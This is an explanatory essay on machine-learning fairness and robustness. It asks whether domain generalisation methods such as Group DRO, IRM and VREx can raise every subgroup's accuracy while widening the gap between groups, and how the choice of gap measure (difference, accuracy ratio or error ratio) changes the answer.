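# Whether domain generalisation methods that raise every subgroup's accuracy can widen the gap between them

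## Distribution shift, subgroups and domain generalisation

Domain generalisation methods aim to produce models that work well in new settings. Developers train a model on data from several sources, such as a handful of hospitals, and want it to do well at a hospital that supplied no data. In an invented example, one such hospital compares two models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The older model is right for 80% of the men and 74% of the women. The newer one, trained with a domain generalisation method, is right for 88% of the men and 78% of the women. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points for men and four for women, so the gap (the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's) grows from six points to ten even though both groups do better.

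Under the worst-group criterion, the hospital should choose the model with the higher accuracy for whichever group does worst. Women do worst under both models, and the new model is more accurate for them (78% against 74%), so the hospital should choose the new model. Under the parity criterion, the model with the smaller gap is fairer, so the hospital should keep the old one. Finding out how often real methods produce this pattern takes empirical work, and choosing between the criteria when they do is an ethical decision.

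### Why models fail in new places

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Its many causes in medicine include laboratory methods, batches of chemicals, diet, environmental exposures and genetics (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, *Rural Readiness*, 2026). Any of these can change the joint distribution of patient information and true diagnoses. A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution, in practice usually one hospital, one country or one type of camera.

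Shift is especially harmful when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Because the rates differed so much, any feature of an image that identified the hospital also strongly predicted the diagnosis, and a separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

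The pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's patient care network, which had supplied no training data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

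The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 figure is rather uncertain. A second experiment by Zech and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They resampled the training data to vary the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the model performed about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When they differed about tenfold, the model did better at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

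### Domains and subgroups

A subgroup, or group, is a set of people or cases in the data for which someone measures a model's accuracy separately, such as women, people over 60 or patients from one region. Groups are easily confused with domains. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless in the mathematics because both are labels that divide the data.

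Domains and subgroups sometimes coincide in practice. Dwork and colleagues consider rural populations far from any research hospital. There the neglected group has its own domain, so a better result in the worst domain is a better result for that group. Sex is different because nearly every hospital treats both men and women. A hospital's error rate is then an average over its groups, weighted by their share of the patients. In the opening example, with equal numbers of men and women, the hospital's error falls from 23% to 17%. If methods are judged by error in the worst hospital, this counts as an improvement of six percentage points, however it is divided between men and women. A method can therefore do very well on this measure without being fair to patients within each hospital.

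Some recent work measures both. *CIV-DG* (2026) treats hospitals as domains and compares age groups on chest X-rays. It reports a higher AUC than its baseline in every age group, with a marked improvement among patients over 60, the hardest group, and describes this as fairness across demographics. The improvement among the over-60s matters for the worst-group criterion, whereas a gain in every group does not by itself show whether the gap narrowed.

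In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) distinguish subpopulation shift, where every group in the test data also appears in training but in different proportions, from the case where the test population is absent from training. Using a model at an unseen hospital usually involves a mixture of the two, because the training data includes men and women but no patients from that hospital.

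### What the methods change in training

Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in domain $e$, meaning its expected loss on data from that domain. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, state the goal of domain generalisation as

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R_e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains every possible domain, including those nobody has sampled. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and minimises the average loss:

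$$\min_f \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \frac{n_e}{n} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training domains, $n_e$ is the number of examples from domain $e$, and $n$ is the total. In practice, the sample average is used to estimate each risk. A hospital that supplied 90% of the images gets 90% of the weight, so a model can do badly on a small hospital with unusual patients without changing the average much.

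Nobody can compute the maximum over unseen domains, and no method can guarantee a good result there without some assumption. Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the observed populations are identical and the new one differs markedly from them, there is little reason to expect what was learned to transfer. Each family of methods therefore minimises something that developers can compute on the training domains, and relies on new domains resembling the old ones in some particular respect.

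Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever training group or domain currently does worst, instead of the average loss. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives each group a weight and adjusts it during training so that groups with higher loss count for more. The groups were combinations of a label and an attribute, such as blond men in a task of classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs. Large networks can fit the training data perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero, so the worst group's loss gives no more guidance than the average. The method worked once the researchers regularised the network more strongly, for example by stopping training early. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under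 ordinary training to convergence and 88.3% under Group DRO with early stopping, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Domain generalisation studies use the same method with hospitals or other domains as the groups.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into a part that extracts features from the input and a classifier that works on those features. It trains the model to extract features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. A mark that reveals the hospital is not such a feature, because its relation to pneumonia differs between hospitals. The practical version adds a penalty for each domain that measures how much rescaling the classifier would still reduce the loss there. The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. In the runs by Creager and colleagues,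 test accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary training and 65.5% with IRM, while an ideal model could reach at most 75%. The proof that IRM finds the right features needs restrictive assumptions, including linear data and many training domains.

Feature alignment aims to give a model's internal features the same distribution in every domain. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across domains. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) add a second network that predicts the domain from the features, and train the main network to make those predictions fail. DANN was first used for domain adaptation, a related problem where developers already have some data from the target domain. Alignment causes a problem when the condition being predicted is more common in some domains than in others. If 34% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another, a feature that tracks pneumonia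 accurately cannot have the same distribution at both, so alignment works against the signal the model needs.

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) adds the variance of the risks across training domains to the ordinary loss. This favours models that perform about equally well on all the training domains, in the hope that they will also do so on new ones. The variance falls when the worst domain improves but also when the best domain gets worse, and only the ordinary loss term discourages the latter.

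Augmentation changes the training examples but not the objective. Developers blend images from different domains, or redraw an image in the style of another domain, so that the training data covers more of the variation in images the model might be given. MixStyle similarly mixes feature statistics inside the network.

### Measures of group fairness

Accuracy is the share of a group's cases that the model gets right. It combines two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, so medical studies often report them separately. The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. If 100 women at a hospital have pneumonia and the model flags 70 of them, the true positive rate for women is 70%.

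Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. Real models rarely meet either condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. For equalised odds with two groups, a common measure is the average of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. If the true positive rates differ by ten points and the false positive rates by four, the distance is seven. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same proportion of each group, whatever their members' true condition. Departures from all three conditions are differences between groups, so they measure the gap. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, and a model can improve on it while any of these differences grows.

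### Why researchers expected robustness to bring fairness

Around 2020 there was good reason to think that one set of methods would serve both domain generalisation and fairness. Creager and colleagues matched methods from the two fields in a table, according to the statistic each one equalises or optimises. A robustness method becomes a fairness method when the groups in its formula are defined by sex, for example, instead of by hospital. The table pairs VREx with a fairness method that equalises risk across demographic groups. It pairs IRM with group sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Equalised odds is paired with a version of DANN that aligns features separately for each label.

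Their own technique estimates a useful way to divide the training data when it has no group labels, then passes that division to IRM or Group DRO. On a large dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic ones, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0% but lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested the idea directly on the same kind of comments. They built two training domains in which comments that mention a given identity, such as Black or Muslim, were mostly toxic, and a test domain in which that relation was reversed. For comments about Black people, test accuracy was 48.2% with ordinary training and 58.1% with IRM. IRM also improved fairness, reducing the distance from equalised odds from 49.6 points to 29.8. For comments about neurodiverse people, IRM did not improve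 accuracy and hardly improved fairness.

The experiment's reach is limited because the shortcut that ordinary training learned was the group itself, so a method that removed the shortcut was bound to improve fairness too. If the shortcut had been a hospital's scanner, removing it would have made the model more robust without necessarily changing the gap between men and women. Adragna and colleagues wrote only that fairness and accuracy may align in some cases of shift. They also found that IRM had probably used the length of the comment in place of identity. When they switched to a text representation that carried no information about length, IRM's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

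In later theoretical work, Li and Zhang (2024) prove in *FAIRM* that one invariance method can have good fairness and generalisation properties together, provided the training domains are diverse enough. On clinical data, however, Zhang and colleagues had already found no gain in fairness over ordinary training without a loss in overall performance.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training now

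Domain generalisation methods often improve little on ordinary training, and any claim about their effect on subgroups has to account for this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. Six years later, results on large benchmarks are much the same.

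The largest recent one, by Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, covers more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. None of twelve alternative training objectives significantly beat ordinary training overall, either on unseen datasets or with the phone on an unseen part of the body. Over the whole range of settings they tried, the familiar methods lost more often than they won:

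| Training objective | Runs that beat ordinary training | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 40.6% | −1.2 |
| Group DRO | 39.9% | −0.8 |
| VREx | 33.6% | −4.6 |
| ERM++ (ordinary training, better tuned) | 52.9% | 0.0 |

Combinations did better. ERM++ with a change to the network's architecture gained 2.9 points on unseen datasets, and adding a pretraining step to that pair gained 4.9 points on unseen phone positions. Napoli and Borin also found that developers miss much of the possible improvement because, without data from the new domain, they have to choose between versions of a model by its accuracy on the old domains.

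Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals. The specialised methods were usually only slightly better than ordinary training, and none was consistently best. In sentiment analysis, the best specialised method scored 66.6%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training. The exception was motor fault diagnosis, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%.

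*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes one explanation, which is that the added penalties raise the error on the training data and so cancel the gains in transfer. Pretraining also matters. Teterwak and colleagues sorted test images by how well a large pretrained model matched them to their labels before any domain generalisation training. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest.

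Other papers do report gains, some of them large. *PhaseAT* (2026) reports an average of 85.7% on tumour images from unseen hospitals, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and about 81 to 82% for other recent methods. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that IRM and VREx both improve on ordinary training for retinal images. Papers that introduce a new method tend to present it favourably, so a neutral benchmark deserves more weight. Still, *PhaseAT* gained most where the training hospital offered the strongest shortcuts, as one would expect of such a method. These methods probably make a real difference on some tasks with a strong shortcut to remove, and little difference on most others.

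Nearly all of these figures are averages over everyone in the unseen domain, so a gain of eight points could be eight points for every patient, or twelve for half and four for the rest.

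## When every group gains and the gap still grows

Suppose two models are tested at a hospital that supplied no training data. The model from ordinary training is right for 80% of younger patients and 60% of older ones, while the model from a domain generalisation method is right for 92% and 66%. Older patients have the lower accuracy under both models and gain only 6 points, compared with 12 for younger patients, so the gap grows from 20 points to 26. If the two groups are the same size, average accuracy rises from 70% to 79%.

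### Exact definitions

Fix a set of test data in which every case belongs to one of $K$ groups. Following Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write $A_g(f)$ for the percentage accuracy of a model $f$ on group $g$'s test cases. Worst-group accuracy $W$, best-group accuracy $B$ and the gap $G$ are then

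$$W(f)=\min_g A_g(f), \qquad B(f)=\max_g A_g(f), \qquad G(f)=B(f)-W(f).$$

Every group gains from a new model $f'$ if $A_g(f')>A_g(f)$ for each $g$. This is slightly stronger than the usual definition of a Pareto improvement in economics, which only requires that no group loses and at least one gains.

Developers need to score both models on the same test data. Suppose a developer measured the old model at one hospital and the new model at another, where the old model would have scored 90% and 64%. At the second hospital, each group's true gain is two points, and the gap is 26 points under both models. The apparent widening would come entirely from a difference between the two hospitals' patients.

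Testing both models on the same cases also reduces the effect of chance, which matters because the worst-served group is often small. With separate samples of 200 older patients for each model, a measured gain of six points has a standard error of nearly five. When both models label the same 200 patients, the difference depends only on the patients that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and the estimate is usually much more precise.

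### The arithmetic of the gap

Let $b$ be the best group and $w$ the worst, and suppose they are the same groups under both models. Write $\Delta_g = A_g(f')-A_g(f)$ for a group's gain. Then

$$G(f')-G(f)=\big[A_b(f')-A_w(f')\big]-\big[A_b(f)-A_w(f)\big]=\Delta_b-\Delta_w.$$

The gap changes by the best group's gain minus the worst group's gain. In the example this is 12 − 6 = 6 points. It makes no difference to the formula whether the gains are positive. If younger patients had gained nothing and older patients had lost six points, the gap would also have grown by six, so a change in the gap alone can't tell anyone whether the worst-off group was helped or harmed. (The identity is about differences in percentage points, and ratio measures can give another answer.)

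The formula needs a correction if the groups change places. With two groups, the new gap is $|L+\Delta_b-\Delta_w|$, where $L$ is the best group's original lead. As the trailing group's extra gain increases, the gap shrinks to zero and then grows again as that group moves ahead. It ends up wider than before only if the extra gain is more than $2L$. For example, if accuracies rise from 72% and 68% to 74% and 84%, the trailing group gains 14 points more than the other, which is more than twice the original lead of four, and the gap grows from four points to ten. In the hospital example this is impossible if both groups gain, because older patients would have to gain over 40 points more than younger patients but have only 40 points to gain.

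With three or more groups, the general version is

$$G(f')-G(f)=\big[B(f')-B(f)\big]-\big[W(f')-W(f)\big],$$

where the best and worst groups may be different ones before and after. Suppose accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% become 82%, 90% and 66%. The group that started best gained less than the group that started worst, and yet the gap grew from 20 points to 24, because the middle group overtook both. The converse is simpler. If the group that started best gains more than the group that started worst, the gap must grow whatever the others do, since the new maximum is at least as high as the first group's new accuracy and the new minimum is at most the second's.

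A middle group can also lose accuracy while worst-group accuracy rises and the gap shrinks. This happens if three groups go from 80%, 75% and 60% to 80%, 68% and 66%, where the second group loses seven points. A study therefore has to report every group's accuracy to show that every group gained.

### Why the worst-group objective allows this

Group DRO trains a model by solving a problem that Konti and colleagues write as

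$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g \, \mathcal{L}_g(f_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the loss on group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The inner maximum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the best group's loss does not count at all. In terms of accuracy, models that score 92% and 66%, 80% and 66%, or 66% and 66% are all equally good by this standard, and all three beat 80% and 60%. The objective contains no preference for a wide gap or a narrow one.

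The same rule is also a fairness criterion. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, define a minimax fair model as

$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in\Delta H}\;\max_{1\le k\le K}\;\epsilon_k(h),$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the error rate on group $k$, and $\Delta H$ contains all models that choose at random, with fixed probabilities, among the members of a class $H$. They find $h^*$ by simulating a game. In each round a "regulator" increases the weight of groups with high error and a "learner" fits the best model to the reweighted data. The final model draws evenly from the models of all the rounds. If several models reach the same worst-group error, a second procedure chooses the one with the lowest overall error. Between 92% and 66% on the one hand and 80% and 66% on the other, this tie-break selects the first, which has the wider gap.

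A minimax fair model is never worse for any group than a model of the same class that equalises the groups' errors. If the equal-error model has error $e$ for every group, the minimax model's highest group error is at most $e$, because it has the lowest highest-group error of any model in the class.

Diana and colleagues compared a minimax model with an equal-error model on COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. They protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time, and used the same type of classifier for both models. Group errors were between 38% and 39% under the equal-error model, and between 29.5% and about 32.5% under the minimax model. Switching from the equal-error model to the minimax model therefore lowers every group's error by at least five points but widens the gap from about one point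 to three. These results are on the training data, so they illustrate what each objective selects, not how well either model would do on new defendants.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends the rule to the other groups. A lexicographically fair model first minimises the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that achieve this, then the third highest, and so on. With only two groups, the second step maximises the better group's accuracy, so among models that do equally well for the worst group, it selects the one with the widest gap. Any change that raises every group's accuracy also counts as an improvement under this rule, because it raises the lowest accuracy, the second lowest and each one after that.

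With three groups, a tiny estimation error can change the size of the gap. In an example from the same paper, one model has accuracies of 50%, 50% and 100%, and another has slightly under 50%, 100% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model, whose gap is 50 points. If a developer slightly overestimates the lowest possible worst-group error, the rule can allow an even mixture of the two models, with accuracies of slightly under 50%, 75% and 75%. The rule then selects the mixture because its second-worst group does much better, and the gap falls to about 25 points. The paper proposes a more stable definition for this reason.

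An objective can use the groups' gains instead of their final accuracies. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the groups as parties bargaining over a single shared model. Minimising the worst group's loss corresponds to the "Rawlsian" solution, after the philosopher John Rawls. Another solution maximises the smallest gain over a baseline. If the baseline is the old model and the available models allow equal gains, this rule produces them, and by the identity above the gap stays at 20 points. Han and colleagues object to both rules because a unit of loss may not mean the same thing for two groups if one is much harder to predict than the other.

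Some papers confuse the worst-group criterion with parity. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe Rawlsian fairness as improving the outcomes of the worst-off group, but formalise it as minimising the variance of average utility between groups. If utility is measured by accuracy, the variance in the hospital example rises from 100 to 169. The old model is therefore fairer by their formula, although the new one is better for the worst-off group. Even a model that is right for 50% of each group would be fairer than both by this formula, because its variance is zero.

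In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat each group's error and the gap between groups as separate criteria. One model dominates another if it is no worse on any of these criteria and strictly better on at least one. Neither hospital model dominates the other, since the new one has lower errors and the old one has the smaller gap. They take no position on which model is better, but they cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants preferred a more equal division that left everyone with less.

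### Moving towards the frontier and moving along it

Changing a model to help the worst-served group sometimes harms the best-served group, but not always. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) distinguishes these cases using the Pareto frontier, the set of available models for which no alternative is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

On the frontier, one group can gain only if another loses. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves a version of this for a family of models indexed by a parameter. As the parameter increases, one group's risk strictly falls and the other's strictly rises. So if there are only two groups and the same one stays ahead, any gain for the worst group along the frontier must shrink the gap. If the model with 92% and 66% accuracy is on the frontier, another model there might have 88% and 70%, which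 reduces the gap from 26 points to 18.

Moving along the frontier can't raise every group's accuracy, because there one group gains only if another loses. If every group gained, either the old model was inside the frontier or the frontier moved because developers added inputs or used a more capable class of models. The first explanation is quite plausible in domain generalisation, because nobody fitted the old model to the unseen hospital. If that model relies on a shortcut that fails there, better models probably exist for both groups. Removing the shortcut moves the model towards the frontier, and no trade-off determines how the groups share the improvement.

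Martinez and colleagues point out that with two groups, the model on the frontier with the best worst-group accuracy also has the smallest gap. A developer who could pick any model on the frontier would therefore not have to choose between the two criteria. In practice, developers compare a few trained models, some of them well inside the frontier, where the criteria can conflict. With three groups, the criteria can conflict even on the frontier. Going from 90%, 70% and 66% to 80%, 78% and 64% shrinks the gap by eight points and helps the middle group, but lowers the worst group's accuracy by two points.

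Martinez and colleagues propose minimax Pareto fairness, which selects the model on the Pareto frontier with the lowest worst-group risk. Restricting the choice to the frontier rules out what they call unnecessary harm. For example, a model with group accuracies of 80% and 66% isn't acceptable if one with 92% and 66% is available, even though the worst group does equally well under both.

They tested it on MIMIC-III, a dataset of clinical notes from intensive care patients in Boston. The task was to predict who would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome. Including the outcome meant that accuracy was counted separately for patients who died, for whom ordinary training did very badly. The results below are averages over five splits of the data.

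| Model | Average accuracy over patients (%) | Average over groups (%) | Worst group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Replacing ordinary training with the minimax Pareto model raised accuracy for the worst-served group of patients by over 50 points and narrowed the gap by 63. Average accuracy fell by 13 points, a familiar kind of trade-off between groups. The last row adds a correction after training that aims to equalise accuracy. This narrowed the gap by another six points, although each gap has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The worst group's accuracy did not improve, and the average over groups fell by six points.

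Penalising unfairness during training can have a similar effect. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies such a penalty to logistic regression on three samples of employment data, and on all three the models fall significantly short of the Pareto frontier.

### When the inputs favour one group

Sometimes the available information makes a wider gap unavoidable if both groups are to gain. Liang and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no score that is right for 75% of one group and two thirds of another, where half of each group has the condition. A model that ignores the score and tosses a coin is right for 50% of both groups. If a model follows the score with probability $t$ and tosses a coin otherwise, the accuracies are

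$$A_1 = 50 + 25t, \qquad A_2 = 50 + 16.7t,$$

and the gap is about $8.3t$. Following the score more often helps both groups and widens the gap. No other way of using this score gives a different combination of accuracies, except by doing worse than chance, so the only way to eliminate the gap is to throw the information away.

Liang and colleagues call inputs like these group-skewed. One group has lower error than the other under the model that is best for it, and equal or lower error under the model that is best for the other group. They suggest that this could happen if, for instance, medical data is recorded more accurately for high-income patients than for low-income ones. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best model. Of the two healthcare datasets they examined, one was skewed and the other was a borderline case in which both groups could reach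 equal error at their best.

The journal version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), proves that a change which raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap can be optimal, for someone who values accuracy and equality, only if the inputs are skewed. It calls such a change "justified" in exactly that case. Here "justified" means only that the change suits some weighting of accuracy against equality, whether or not that weighting is a good one. The paper leaves for future work the case where training data differs from the data used to judge the model, so its theory can describe which models exist for an unseen hospital but not which of them a domain generalisation method will find.

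The result is especially clear if the inputs reveal which group each patient belongs to. A model can then treat the groups separately, so it can lower one group's error without raising the other's. Liang and colleagues consider all the models that no other model dominates under their definition, which counts the gap as well as the errors. In this case, all of these models give the worse-off group its lowest possible error and differ only in the better-off group's error. The worst-group criterion alone ranks the model with the smallest gap and the model with the largest gap equally, and the lexicographic version selects the one with the largest.

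Before choosing between two models, a hospital could check whether a third would be better than both. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide statistical tests, based on a finite sample, of whether a given model is on Liang and colleagues' frontier. If the model with 92% and 66% accuracy is not on it, some other model is at least as accurate for both groups, has no larger a gap, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. The tests don't train that better model, but they could show that it's worth looking for.

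### How far the gap can grow

No group's accuracy can exceed 100%, so

$$G(f') = B(f') - W(f') \le 100 - W(f').$$

If the gap was $g$ before and is wider now, then $g < G(f') \le 100 - W(f')$, so $W(f') < 100 - g$. A gap of 20 points can widen only if the worst group's accuracy stays below 80%. In the example, that accuracy rises to 66%, so the new gap could be at most 34 points. It is 26 points, and a third model could widen it again only if accuracy for older patients stayed below 74%. A series of improvements can therefore widen the gap at first, but the gap has to close if worst-group accuracy approaches 100%.

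The 100% limit on accuracy can also help bound the gap when only average and worst-group accuracy are known, as with Sagawa and colleagues' results on celebrity photographs. The best group does at least as well as the average, so under ordinary training the gap was at least average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, or 53.7 points. Under Group DRO it was at most 100% minus worst-group accuracy, or 11.7 points. The gap was therefore at least 42 points smaller under Group DRO.

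In many medical tasks, though, no model could get near 100% accuracy. Martinez and colleagues show that for two standard loss functions, each group's risk is the sum of a part that no model can remove with the given inputs and a part that depends on how far the model is from that group's best predictor. The first part can differ between groups. If the best possible accuracy were 97% for younger patients and 85% for older ones, a model that reached both would still have a gap of 12 points. Narrowing that gap would require more informative inputs for older patients or lower accuracy for younger ones.

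## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether the gap between two groups widens from one model to another can depend on how it is measured. The ratio of the groups' error rates can grow even as the difference between their accuracies shrinks.

Let $B$ and $W$ be best-group and worst-group accuracy in per cent, as before. Three measures compare the groups under a single model:

- the difference, $G = B - W$, which is the gap in percentage points
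- the accuracy ratio, $B/W$
- the error ratio, $(100-W)/(100-B)$

The difference is an absolute measure and the two ratios are relative ones. Another relative measure describes a change of model. The share of a group's errors that the new model removes is

$$S_g=\frac{\Delta_g}{100-A_g(f)},$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the group's gain in accuracy. If a group's error rate falls from 40% to 15%, the new model removes 25/40 of its errors, or 62.5%.

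### Two reversals

Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% for younger patients and from 40% to 15% for older ones. The difference halves, from 20 points to 10, but older patients' error rate goes from twice that of younger patients to three times. This ratio rises because the model removes 75% of younger patients' errors and only 62.5% of older patients'. As long as the same group has the lower error rate before and after, the ratio rises exactly when that group's errors fall by the larger percentage.

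In a much harder task, accuracy might rise from 10% to 30% for one group and from 5% to 20% for another. The difference doubles from five to ten percentage points, but the ratio of the two accuracies falls from 2 to 1.5, so the gap narrows by that measure.

### What a wider difference implies

These conflicts follow a pattern. Both ratios can be written in terms of the difference:

$$\frac{100-W}{100-B}=1+\frac{G}{100-B}, \qquad \frac{B}{W}=1+\frac{G}{W}.$$

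Let $B$ be the best group's accuracy in per cent, and $G$ the gap in percentage points between the best and worst groups. The error ratio, which is the worst group's error divided by the best group's, equals $1 + G/(100-B)$. If every group gains, $B$ rises and $100-B$ falls, so if $G$ also rises, the error ratio must rise too. It becomes infinite if the best group reaches 100%. The proof holds for any number of groups, even if their ranking changes.

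The accuracy ratio, however, can rise or fall, because it depends on $G/W$, and both the difference $G$ and worst-group accuracy $W$ rise. It rises only if $G$ grows by a larger percentage than $W$. In the second reversal, the difference doubled but worst-group accuracy quadrupled, so the ratio fell.

The same formulas show that if every group gains and the accuracy ratio rises, the difference must have risen. So a wider accuracy ratio implies a wider difference, which implies a wider error ratio, and neither implication works in reverse. Leaving ties aside, only four patterns are possible:

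| Accuracies before → after (%) | Accuracy ratio | Difference (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 60 → 85 and 75 | 1.33 → 1.13 | 20 → 10 | 2 → 1.67 |
| 80 and 60 → 95 and 85 | 1.33 → 1.12 | 20 → 10 | 2 → 3 |
| 10 and 5 → 30 and 20 | 2 → 1.5 | 5 → 10 | 1.06 → 1.14 |
| 80 and 60 → 92 and 66 | 1.33 → 1.39 | 20 → 26 | 2 → 4.25 |

The gap narrows on all three measures in the top row and widens on all three in the bottom row, which is the hospital example from the previous section. The error ratio makes it easiest to show that a method increased inequality, and the accuracy ratio makes it easiest to show that a method reduced it.

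The difference and the error ratio also conflict in published results. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, trained models to predict people's numeracy from their written answers. They defined groups by combinations of gender, race, age and income. Without any fairness method, the false positive rate was 22% in the best-served group and 50% in the worst-served. Adversarial training, which works like DANN but hides demographic attributes instead of the domain, lowered these rates to 14% and 38%. The difference fell from 28 points to 24, but the ratio rose from 2.3 to 2.7.

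The four-point fall could be chance, since the rates have standard deviations of two to four points over five runs. The second model was not clearly better either. Balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases the model gets right) hardly changed, at 70% and 71%, so the drop in false alarms probably came with more missed cases.

### Floor and ceiling effects

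An error ratio becomes very sensitive as the best group's error rate approaches zero. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, tried to help small groups by generating artificial training examples for them from the larger groups they belong to. On a task of spotting smiles in celebrity photographs, the false positive rates fell from 6% and 34% to 2% and 21%. The difference narrowed from 28 points to 19, but the ratio nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 10.5. Rounding alone makes the second ratio imprecise, because a reported 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the ratio between about 8 and 14. (Balanced accuracy fell by five points, so this model wasn't better all round either.)

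The difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups has to be small when both are near 0% or near 100%, so it tends to grow and then shrink as models improve. For example, suppose the best group's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are always three times the worst group's. When the worst group's accuracy is 5%, the best group's is 14%, a difference of 9 points. When the worst group reaches 40%, the best group has 67%, a difference of 27 points, and when the worst group reaches 90%, the best group has 96%, a difference of 6 points. A method that raises a model from very low to middling accuracy will therefore often widen the difference, even if it doesn't tend to favour one group.

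Accuracy ratios can also make a gap look small because guessing already gets many cases right. If half the patients have the condition, guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracies of 60% and 55% have a ratio of only 1.09, although the first group is twice as far above chance. Where some errors can't be removed, it can make more sense to compare each group's accuracy with the best achievable for that group.

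### Matching the measure to the harm

Suppose the errors in the first reversal are missed diagnoses, and there are 1,000 sick patients in each age group. The old model misses 200 younger patients and 400 older ones, and the new model misses 50 younger patients and 150 older ones. The excess among older patients falls from 200 missed diagnoses to 100, so the gap has halved if it is measured by how many people the inequality harms.

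Epidemiologists would call the error ratio here a relative risk. An older patient's diagnosis is now three times as likely to be missed as a younger patient's, up from twice. The ratio is useful for finding causes. Older patients' share of all missed diagnoses rose from two thirds to three quarters, so developers should probably look at that group next.

The same problem arises in research on health inequality. When death rates fall in every social class, the absolute difference between classes often shrinks while the relative difference grows, so inequality can appear to fall or rise depending on the measure. Epidemiologists usually advise reporting both measures, together with the rates themselves.

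The number of missed cases per thousand patients, unlike the number per thousand sick patients, also depends on how common the condition is in each group. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones are sick, the old model misses 40 older patients and 4 younger ones per thousand, and the new model misses 15 and 1. The difference between the groups falls from 36 per thousand to 14, but the ratio rises from 10 to 15.

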